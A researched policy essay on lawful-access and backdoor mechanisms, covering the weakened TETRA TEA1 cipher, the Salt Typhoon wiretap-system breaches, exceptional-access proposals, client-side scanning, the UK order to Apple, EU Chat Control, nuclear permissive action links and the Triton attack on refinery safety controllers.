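TETRA is a European radio standard. Police forces, armies and emergency services use it in many countries, and other operators use it to send commands to pipelines, railways and power grids. Its ciphers were available only to approved parties under strict confidentiality agreements. One cipher, TEA1, was for general use and officially had an 80-bit key.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and found that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting anything. This reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of about 281 trillion (2^48), to about 4.3 billion. The researchers' program tried all of them in about 52 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

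An attacker with only a radio receiver can decrypt both live traffic and old recordings. With the key, they can also encrypt forged messages. The weakness dated from the 1990s and became public in July 2023, so users had relied on the flawed cipher for about 25 years.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Zetter questioned Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the TETRA committee at ETSI, the European standards body. He said that the designers had to weaken TEA1 to get permission to export it, and that they had "some assistance from some government authorities". He doubted that "backdoor" was the right word and said he knew of no attacks on TETRA. Murgatroyd agreed when Zetter replied that an intelligence agency wouldn't announce an attack.

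Murgatroyd also thought a 32-bit key had probably been long enough 25 years earlier. This is hard to believe, since the civilian standard of the 1990s used 56-bit keys, which have about 17 million times as many possible values. Crypto Museum reports that the researchers answered ETSI's claim by running their cracking tool on a laptop from 1998.

Some outsiders seem to have known about the weakness long before most customers did. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable about Italian TETRA equipment for Iran, which described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Meijer and colleagues also learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same flaw, but did not plan to publish it. Manufacturers knew about the shorter key, and an ETSI spokeswoman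 said they could have advised their customers, but buyers could easily believe they were getting 80-bit security. According to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, ETSI decided to publish the ciphers only after the Dutch team reverse-engineered them.

Murgatroyd had said that users with high security needs should add end-to-end encryption on top of TETRA. Meijer and colleagues also recommended it, but warned that they couldn't vouch for it because the products were secret. In 2025 the same team examined one of these products, taken from a Sepura radio. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that intelligence agencies and special forces use this kind of encryption, and that one variant deliberately cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

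A 56-bit key is much harder to break than a 32-bit one. At the speed of the TEA1 search, one graphics card would need about 28 years to try every 56-bit key, and 330 cards would need about a month, although the cipher is different, so the real speed may differ. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, quotes a *WIRED* report that it is unclear who uses the weakened variant or whether they know about it. The programme of WHY2025, a conference where the team presented its work, describes a way to inject false voice messages into encrypted channels. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers found that a fix for one of the 2023 flaws was insufficient.

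### Salt Typhoon and the American wiretap mandate

The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept a customer's communications. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and had possibly spent months inside the systems that handle wiretap requests. Security specialists called on regulators to reconsider the law, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

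The privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA had required carriers to build, but officials have not established this. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but said that these were not necessarily the way in. At two of the victims, forensic analysis showed that the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system.

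Many of the known entry points were ordinary. The hackers exploited vulnerabilities in Cisco routers, and US agencies and their allies told carriers to set stronger passwords and turn off Telnet, an old tool for controlling machines remotely. At those two victims, at least, the wiretap system was a target for theft after the hackers had broken in elsewhere. Investigators may yet find that the hackers got in through the wiretap system in other cases.

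The wiretap systems were valuable to foreign intelligence services, which could use them to learn which of their agents the US had discovered. The systems held requests for surveillance of suspected criminals and spies, as Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) explains. The hackers also took huge amounts of data about who was communicating with whom, when and where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts, as The Record reported in December 2024. They obtained communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

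Much of this harm might have happened without CALEA, because an intruder deep inside a carrier's network can often collect call records and messages from ordinary equipment. Some list of surveillance targets would also exist, since carriers have to keep track of the court orders they receive. CALEA added to the harm mainly by requiring carriers' networks to include systems that hold those orders and can tap calls, though nobody has published an estimate of how much it added.

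The investigation began in the late spring or early summer of 2024. In December officials still could not say the hackers were gone, and many of the breached systems had inadequate logs. The FBI later said the campaign had reached more than 80 countries and included government, transport, hotel and military networks, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. Hotels don't have CALEA systems, so the group evidently had other ways of breaking in.

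According to EPIC, the FBI responded to the intrusions by recommending that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, even though a carrier's wiretap system cannot read them. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, concluded that CALEA also obliges them to secure their networks against unlawful interception (EPIC, *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System*, 2025). By the end of February, the industry was trying to remove its obligations to the commission over poor cybersecurity.

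In February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in one of its surveillance systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the system held records of the numbers that monitored phones had called or received calls from. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the bureau uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The FBI told The Hill that the intruders, whom press reports linked to China, got in through a third party.

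This breach hit the government's own records rather than a port inside a carrier, so it is weak evidence about CALEA's technical requirements. It is better evidence about whether authorities can keep secrets safe. Proposals for exceptional access usually assume that some authority can protect a valuable secret for many years, but here the main US domestic intelligence agency failed to protect a list of the people it was watching.

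### Counting the benefits and the failures

Police wiretaps far outnumber the known cases of intruders misusing wiretaps. The US courts publish yearly counts of criminal wiretaps and the resulting arrests and convictions. They counted 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, the year Blaze examined, excluding intelligence surveillance. Federal law allows these wiretaps only if a judge finds that ordinary investigative methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous, which suggests that many of them provided evidence that would have been hard to get otherwise.

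Those arrests and convictions can't all be credited to CALEA, however. Some suspects would have been convicted on other evidence. Police also tapped telephones long before 1994 by connecting equipment to the line, and carriers could still have helped them without a legal mandate. The mandate's benefit is the useful wiretaps that would have been impossible or too slow without it. Their share can't be calculated from the total number of wiretaps, but it could be large, because modern networks carry calls, texts and internet traffic in ways that make improvised tapping difficult.

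The number of failures is even harder to estimate. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many interception systems are in use, how long they have been in use, and how many have been breached, including breaches nobody noticed. Nobody appears to have published such a rate for any country.

Known breaches are a poor substitute because they are a selected sample. They probably overstate the danger in one respect, since interception systems that work without trouble don't make the news, but they also exclude intrusions that nobody detected. The Athens operation came to light because of a bad software update, and the TEA1 weakness because three researchers took a radio apart.

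It is also misleading to compare the number of lawful wiretaps with the number of phones that intruders tapped. The Athens intruders tapped only about 100 phones, but one belonged to the head of government. Depending on what the intruders heard, the harm from a few taps like that could outweigh the benefit of many successful drug investigations.

Discovery took about seven months in Athens, more than three years at Juniper and about 25 years for TEA1. An operator's report that nobody has ever broken into its interception system is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe, especially if the operator keeps poor logs.

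## Can access for the authorities be designed safely?

Most proposals for exceptional access since 2015 try to avoid a large central store of keys. Some require the police to physically have the suspect's phone, and others make each decryption expensive or publicly visible. Whether any of them is worth its risks depends partly on how many investigations need such access.

### The case for access

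A judge can approve a search that nobody can carry out. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* gives the example of Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage. Apple normally keeps keys to each customer's iCloud data, which let it restore the data of someone who has lost a phone and comply with warrants. When a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple keeps no key and cannot decrypt the account for the police.

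Locked phones create the same problem. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data*, in 2017 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office reported hundreds of encrypted devices that it could not open, and the FBI reported thousands. The FBI claimed nearly 7,800 for the year, but the *Washington Post* reported in May 2018 that the bureau had counted many devices more than once because it drew on three separate databases. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

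Even 1,000 locked devices is a lot for one agency, but the count doesn't measure how many investigations failed. Some of the phones presumably held nothing useful, and sometimes police could get the same evidence from a cloud backup or from the other person in a conversation. Supporters of access also raise the issue of fairness between police forces. The FBI could pay for a way into the San Bernardino phone, but Scholars Strategy Network points out that small local departments, which investigate most crime, may not be able to afford unlocking tools.

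The other main argument for access is child abuse. Reports of online child sexual abuse rose from one million in 2010 to over 23 million in 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*. Companies find much of this material by scanning content they can read, so officials fear that reports will fall sharply as more services adopt end-to-end encryption. That fear is reasonable, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how many children are rescued or offenders caught. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) noted in *Bugs in our Pockets* that Facebook alone had reported over 20 million suspected cases in a year, and that proper statistics on the outcomes were not available.

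### Unlocking a phone in police custody

In *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), a Carnegie Endowment working group of former officials and cryptographers looked for common ground. It found no promising way to give police more access to messages in transit, so it concentrated on phones that police have already seized. Requiring physical possession is a useful safeguard because nobody can secretly seize phones on a large scale.

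Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a scheme of this kind, called Clear, which *Wired* described in 2018. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in every phone and guards the private key in a vault.
2. Each phone encrypts its own passcode with the public key and stores the result.
3. Police who have a phone and a warrant make the phone display the encrypted passcode, then send it to the manufacturer.
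4. The manufacturer checks the warrant, decrypts the passcode and sends it back.
5. Once the police unlock the phone, a chip permanently freezes it, so that nobody can alter its contents or use it again.

Clear greatly lowers the risk of mass abuse. Police could not use it to read traffic remotely, and an owner who got back a frozen phone would know that somebody had opened it. It protects less against theft of the master private key. A thief with the key could open any phone they physically held, and so could a border guard whose government had obtained a copy of the key.

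Like earlier escrow schemes, Clear would need many employees with access to the keys to handle all the requests, a problem that ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, raised again. Clear is also vulnerable to decoys. A criminal could steal a phone, copy its encrypted passcode onto a second phone and let the police seize the second one. When officers type in the passcode they got from the manufacturer, the decoy can transmit it to the criminal. Making each phone prove its identity first might prevent this, but it adds another part that has to work.

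In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a design meant to make the manufacturer's secrets less valuable. Each phone would store its own unlocking secret in a protected chip. Police would connect a cable to the phone and request access, which would start a timer of, for example, 72 hours. The phone would release the secret only if the police still had the phone when the timer ran out and could show the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular device. It would also keep evidence that somebody had used the mechanism.

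The delay makes quick, secret searches impossible. An officer can't copy a phone during a traffic stop and hand it back, and a jealous partner can't copy one while its owner is asleep. Savage's scheme therefore lowers the risk of mass abuse at least as much as Ozzie's. It also makes a stolen authorisation less useful, because whoever stole it must keep each phone for days. But ordinary phone thieves can keep phones that long, and so can hostile governments that arrest people. The wait would also be a serious drawback in a kidnapping.

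Both schemes depend on a chip that keeps working as designed even when a skilled attacker has physical access to it. Companies already sell police unlocking tools that defeat such protections. If an attacker could skip Savage's timer or stop Ozzie's chip from freezing the phone, that safeguard would be lost, though the attacker would still need the manufacturer's help or secrets stolen from it.

Savage's version seems somewhat better by the Carnegie group's tests. Under one of them, which *Bugs in our Pockets* quotes, the ability to open one phone should be useful only for that phone, with "no master secret key to use". Clear fails this test as written, because one private key works on every phone from the same manufacturer. Savage's device-specific authorisations come much closer to passing, although the manufacturer still has to protect whatever it uses to produce them.

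### Making each decryption expensive

*Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia, proposes an alternative that needs no key store. An app weakens the encryption by a measured amount, so that a government can break a message if it spends enough on computing. The title refers to the parts of a car that give way in a crash.

Wright and Varia's design requires a government to solve two kinds of puzzle. The first is a huge one based on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which the government has to solve once before it can read anything. They estimated that this could cost from $100 million to several billion dollars. Each message then has its own smaller puzzle, which they thought could cost between $1,000 and $1 million to solve. Even at $1,000 each, reading a million messages would cost $1 billion, so the price alone discourages mass surveillance. The company has no master key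 that a thief could steal.

But the scheme gives access to any government that can afford it, with or without a warrant. China and Russia could pay the entry price as easily as the United States. A team that solved the first puzzle would also have to guard the solution, because anyone who stole it could go straight to the cheaper one. As with the export ciphers, the protection weakens with time. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a recorded message that costs $1,000 to break today will cost about $31 in ten years.

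Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), doubted that police would tolerate prohibitive costs in legitimate investigations. A price high enough to deter a foreign intelligence service would probably also be too high for police to pay in most burglary cases and many murder cases.

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes limiting police access by making it depend on many people's cooperation, rather than by making it expensive. To open a device, police would first need approval from a group of custodians to learn who that device's randomly chosen delegates are. They would then have to find those delegates in person and persuade enough of them to help create an unlocking token. This would make mass abuse very laborious, and a thief could not gain access to every device by stealing from one place. Servan-Schreiber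 and Wheeler did not expect police to prefer the scheme to ordinary escrow, and offered it to start a discussion about trade-offs.

### A silent participant in the chat

These schemes for phones don't help much with live conversations. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested another method in a *Lawfare* essay in 2018. A messaging company normally runs the directory that phones use to look up each person's keys. With a warrant, the company could quietly add the police as an extra member of a suspect's chat. Every phone in the chat would then encrypt its messages to the police as well as the real participants, and the encryption itself would stay intact.

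Critics call this the "ghost" proposal. It has advantages over key escrow because it needs no master decryption key and preserves forward secrecy, since messages sent before the ghost joined remain unreadable. Levy and Robinson compared it to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires.

The company would, however, have to make its app deceive its users. Apps normally show who is in a group, and many let users compare codes to check that nobody has secretly added a key. The company would have to suppress these warnings on suspects' phones, which requires building that ability into everyone's app. A spy who took control of the company's directory could then use it too, without alerting the victims. The ghost proposal removes the risk of a stolen master key, but it does little to prevent mass abuse by a corrupt company or a government that controls one. Abuse on a very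 large scale might still attract attention, because it would require sending so many extra copies of messages.

Kleppmann (2021) objected in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* that ghost users leave no way to check whether the police are acting lawfully. He thought an explicit backdoor with built-in accountability would be less harmful. This position is unusual for a security researcher, but it makes sense if police will get access in some form anyway.

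### Access that leaves a public record

Green and colleagues tried to work out what such accountability would require mathematically. They wanted a system in which even police with stolen keys, or police working with a corrupt judge, could not read a message without leaving a trace everyone could see. They were clear that this would not make abuse impossible.

In the version for future messages, police get a warrant from a judge and then have to "activate" it by posting on a public ledger, which anyone can read and nobody can erase. The post includes some information for the public and a proof that the warrant obeys limits fixed in advance, such as a cap on the number of targets. It also includes the warrant itself, encrypted so that suspects don't learn from the post that they are under surveillance.

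Before sending a message, an app fetches the latest post and encrypts the message twice. The recipient can open the first copy with an ordinary key. The second copy uses a technique called secure computation, which gives the police the message if the warrant covers it and otherwise reveals nothing about its contents. No key in this system opens every message. A thief who stole the police's secrets would still have to post a warrant to read new messages, and once the public noticed, the operators could replace the keys.

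If it worked as specified, this design would reduce both mass abuse and the damage from stolen keys more than any of the other messaging proposals. But police often want messages from before they suspected anyone, for example after a terrorist attack. Green and colleagues ran into a serious obstacle in allowing this. Nobody knows in advance which old messages will matter, so the encryption has to let police open any of them later, but only after they have published a warrant. This requires extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with a proof of a certain fact can open it, in this case that a valid warrant is on the ledger.

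Cryptographers think a general version of this tool is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system of this kind for old messages would provide a form of the tool, so a cleverer design can't avoid the problem entirely. A special-purpose version might still be possible. Although they were trying to build access to past messages, they concluded that it may be inherently prone to abuse.

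Even the version for future messages has practical problems. Phones would need regular updates from the ledger, and every messaging app would need very complicated cryptography. Criminals could still add their own encryption. A public record deters abuse only where the public can do something about the abuse. A government that doesn't mind its citizens knowing it reads their messages could post a million warrants. Green and colleagues did not propose deploying the system. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, presents the system's safeguards as a minimum for any law enforcement backdoor.

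### Scanning on the user's own device

Companies can also search for illegal material before a phone encrypts it. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos before uploading them to iCloud. It used perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from a picture that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly edits it.

In a system of this type, a child-protection organisation sends the company a list of fingerprints of known abuse images and updates it from time to time. The company installs the list on every phone through a software update. The phone computes the fingerprint of each photograph and compares it with the list. If enough photographs match, the company checks them again, usually with a human reviewer, and may report the phone's owner to the authorities.

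*Bugs in our Pockets*, many of whose writers also worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, calls this scanning bulk interception because it searches everyone without a warrant or suspicion. The scanner only matches pictures against a list of fingerprints, so it would detect photographs of the Tiananmen protests as readily as child abuse images if someone added them to the list. Outsiders can't easily check the list, since possessing the original images is a crime. Apple proposed including only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations in different jurisdictions. That would make secret additions harder, but a government could still pass a law requiring additions.

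The list of fingerprints can itself do some harm. One researcher found that fingerprints from PhotoDNA, a widely used Microsoft system, could be turned back into thumbnails of 26 by 26 pixels, sometimes clear enough to identify a face. Putting these fingerprints on a billion phones could therefore expose victims again. Apple's shorter fingerprints appeared much less vulnerable.

The security risk also depends on how much access the scanner has to the device. From 2009, China required a program called Green Dam on all new PCs. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported their use to the authorities. A bug in the program let any website a user visited take over the computer. Abelson and colleagues accept that such an attack would be much less likely with Apple's scanner, which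 did not have unrestricted access to the phone. Green Dam is better evidence for their warning that a scanner's targets can expand than for the claim that every scanner exposes devices to hackers.

Scanning for unknown material causes more mistakes. Europol, the EU's police agency, searched text for about 5,000 words linked to drugs and guns, according to Abelson and colleagues, who expected the same method on phones to flag many hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Scanning leaves no master decryption key to steal, but the target list and the update channel become just as attractive to attackers. It also raises the risk of mass abuse, because the search already covers everyone and a government would only have to change the targets. Apple postponed its scanning system after researchers showed how to fool its fingerprints, and dropped it in December 2022.

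### Hacking under warrant

Police already have an alternative that doesn't require building new means of access into devices. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued that police should use the security flaws already in phones and computers. With a warrant, officers identify the suspect's device and software, choose a flaw they can exploit, and install a tool that copies only what the judge has allowed. The tool reads messages on the device, so end-to-end encryption doesn't stop it.

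Hacking through software flaws limits mass abuse fairly well, since each target takes work and every use risks revealing the flaw. It also involves no master key. But hacking can still expose many people at once. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by making its update server send out a doctored version of the app, which gave them the messages of its whole customer base.

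The main drawback of keeping flaws secret for hacking is that they stay unfixed and can leak. EternalBlue, an attack tool that leaked from the NSA, let the WannaCry worm spread around the world in 2017 and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Police and intelligence agencies also support a market for such tools, and the sellers may also supply less careful customers.

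Bellovin and his colleagues recommended that police report each flaw to the manufacturer as soon as they find it, and keep using it until the suspect's device is repaired. They thought this would work because repairs spread slowly and new flaws keep appearing. Reporting flaws would remove much of the harm, but police can't do it when they buy a tool from a company that won't disclose how it works. Kleppmann also objects that hacking tools provide no way to show that police are using them lawfully.

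Hacking still seems better for messages in most cases, because the flaws exist whether or not police use them, whereas an access mechanism adds a lasting weakness to every device. The comparison is closer for seized phones. A scheme like Savage's could open phones for small police forces that can't afford hacking tools, and would reduce the need to leave flaws unrepaired, but nobody has shown that a manufacturer could run it safely on a large scale.

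### The British order to Apple

In December 2024, after Salt Typhoon, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. Within weeks, the British government ordered Apple to make sure it could decrypt its customers' backups.

The order was a technical capability notice, which the home secretary can issue under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Computer Weekly explains that a notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance. It requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants, and it can require the company to remove encryption that the company has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company is not allowed to tell anyone about it.

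The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February 2025, and Apple soon stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. Existing users there would have to turn it off themselves to keep using iCloud. AP (2025) reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had told members of Congress that the order would violate Americans' rights.

Her concern had some basis. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes an August 2025 court document based on facts the parties agreed to assume for the sake of argument. On those assumed facts, the duties covered iCloud users worldwide. The notice allowed targeted warrants rather than bulk collection, though a single "thematic" warrant could cover many people in one investigation.

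According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that the government had withdrawn this notice and issued another covering only British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that handles complaints about surveillance, then dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed. By August 2026 Apple had filed a new case. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty are pursuing their own challenge.

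On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had to confirm giving Apple a notice, but it did not decide whether the notice was lawful. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's arguments, including that Britain may not order interception abroad and that the law doesn't let ministers dictate which security features a company offers. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that a final hearing is expected in 2027 and that Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in the UK.

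Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. But IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to British customers' backups, photographs and notes, and can hand over the contents in response to a valid request. British police have therefore gained much of the practical access they wanted to these customers' data, and the customers have lost protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's systems or steals its keys. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted by default, but an ordinary iCloud backup can contain a key to stored iMessages.

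The British case also shows why good designs may not settle the dispute. The government asked for a result and left the method to Apple, which withdrew the feature rather than build anything like Savage's timer or a public ledger.

### The European Union

In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on lawful access to data. The Commission promised a further plan in 2026 on technology for accessing encrypted data, and better decryption tools for Europol from 2030. The roadmap does not require companies to add an access mechanism.

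In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that could have required scanning of encrypted messages. Opponents call it "Chat Control". A temporary law let companies scan voluntarily while negotiations continued, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026.

In July the European Parliament came close to rejecting the replacement law. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports that 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejection, but rejection required 360 votes. Parliament added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted content, including content that a phone has not yet encrypted, which rules out scanning on the device under the temporary law. The member states accepted the change by 25 votes to one, with one abstention, according to tportal's *'Kontrola chata'*, and the law now runs until 3 April 2028.

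The permanent regulation is still under negotiation. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that the main disagreement was that member states wanted to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted compulsory scanning of suspects only. *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, by Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the proposal, reported that a round of talks in late September ended without a deal.

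By late November the negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the anoni.net community. They had not agreed whether companies may search for new images and grooming as well as known material, or whether a judge must approve each search. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

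## Have shutdown mechanisms worked in weapons, factories and phones?

The attacks on wiretaps, ciphers and firewalls all involved access mechanisms. Defenders of shutdown mechanisms can point to a better record. For decades, nuclear weapons have had coded locks and chemical plants have had automatic stops. iPhones have had an anti-theft lock since 2013.

### A coded lock inside a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s, mainly because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. At an airfield in Europe, American inspectors had found an aircraft on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors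 asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

In a 1961 memo, Agnew described an early design in which engineers would bury a small decoder deep inside the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket the crew could reach. A switch in the decoder would interrupt the arming circuits until the right code came through the cable. A thief would have to take the bomb apart to wire around the switch.

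The first permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons were combination locks with three or four digits. Later models took six digits and then twelve, and they disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. A thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right. On the most protected models, an attempt to bypass the lock also disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed to be unable to set it off without the code. Most of the design is secret, so outsiders can't check that claim.

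A saboteur could disable a weapon by deliberately entering wrong codes, but would first have to get past the weapon's guards. A lockout would have made the Clipper chip vulnerable to the same kind of sabotage.

Military planners want a nuclear weapon that always works when the president authorises its use and never works otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorised detonation but makes authorised use a bit less reliable, because the code might not arrive in wartime or the lock might jam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they considered readiness more important. The lock was originally called a "prescribed action link", but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping the less restrictive-sounding name would appease the military.

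Commanders eventually accepted PALs, partly because the locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without losing control of their use. But adoption was slow. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of them. The Navy did without PALs at sea, where capture was unlikely and radio contact with submarines was difficult. It relied instead on procedures that required most of a submarine's crew to take part in a launch.

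The conflict between "always" and "never" remains. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that no command system can combine tight control over nuclear weapons with the flexibility that war requires.

According to a popular story, the military defeated its own locks by setting the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 crews had to confirm this combination as part of their checklist. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Both statements could be true, since Blair did not claim that anyone had enabled a missile.

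Whether or not Blair was right about the zeros, he was describing a different device. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) points out that he confused PALs with "use control systems", which block the launch of a missile rather than the arming of its warhead. If he was right, commanders who disliked a lock kept it installed but made it useless. That would be a warning about locks whose holders don't want them, but not evidence that PALs failed.

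It's hard to show how well permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, have worked. As far as the public record goes, nobody has set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but nobody had done so before PALs either. The best argument for them is that a coded lock is much better than relying on someone to destroy the weapon in time. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On President Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

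### Emergency shutdown in chemical plants

Feldgoise and colleagues cite safety instrumented systems as kill switches that already work in industry. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* describes these systems as hardware and software that detect dangerous conditions, then return the plant to safe levels or shut it down. For example, if a sensor shows that the pressure in a tank has passed a set limit, a controller might close a valve without human approval.

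Such a system can make two kinds of error. A failure on demand means that the pressure is dangerous and the system does nothing. A false trip means that the system halts the plant when nothing is wrong. The international standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, sorts safety functions that have to act less than once a year into four bands, called safety integrity levels:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
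|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The standard has no matching bands for false trips, and each plant has to specify how many it can tolerate.

Testing has a large effect on the first kind of error, because a valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it. For a single device, engineers use a simple approximation:

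probability of failure on demand ≈ (hidden faults per year × years between tests) ÷ 2

Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault about once in 100 years. If staff test it every year, a fault lasts six months on average before they find it. The valve is out of order for half a year in every hundred, so its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 200, which is level 2. If they test it every ten years, the probability rises to 1 in 20, which is level 1.

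If the pressure became dangerous once every ten years, the plant would have an accident about that often without the valve. With the valve tested every year, it would have one about every 2,000 years, and with a test every ten years, about every 200. If the valve also tripped falsely once every ten years, about half of its shutdowns would be false alarms. It would still be well worth having, since a false trip might halt production for a week, while an accident could kill people. False trips carry some danger too, because restarting a plant is risky. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit.

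Engineers can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms by using three sensors and acting only when at least two detect danger. If each sensor is wrong on 1 occasion in 100, at least two will be wrong on only about 1 occasion in 3,400. This holds only if the sensors fail independently, so an attacker who can change all three at once removes the protection.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 hackers attacked the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News reconstructed the case in 2019 from interviews and confidential documents. The plant used Triconex safety controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. In June one of them halted part of the plant for no obvious reason. Schneider's specialists examined it in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two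 emergency shutdown systems halted part of the complex again, though engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong.

This time investigators looked more widely and noticed strange traffic between the office network and the workstations that ran the plant. They then found the malware later called Triton. It could read and rewrite the programs inside safety controllers, and had compromised at least six. The hackers seem to have caused the August shutdown by accident. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the safety system halted the plant because the altered code failed a validation check. The malware therefore caused a false trip, though its purpose was probably to cause a failure on demand.

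The security firm FireEye, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*, had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage. They had probably also breached the ordinary control system, so they could have pushed the plant into a dangerous state while the safety controllers failed to respond. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, said the worst case would have involved toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions. The calculation of one accident in 2,000 years assumes that dangerous pressure and a faulty valve coincide only by chance, but a hacker can cause both at once.

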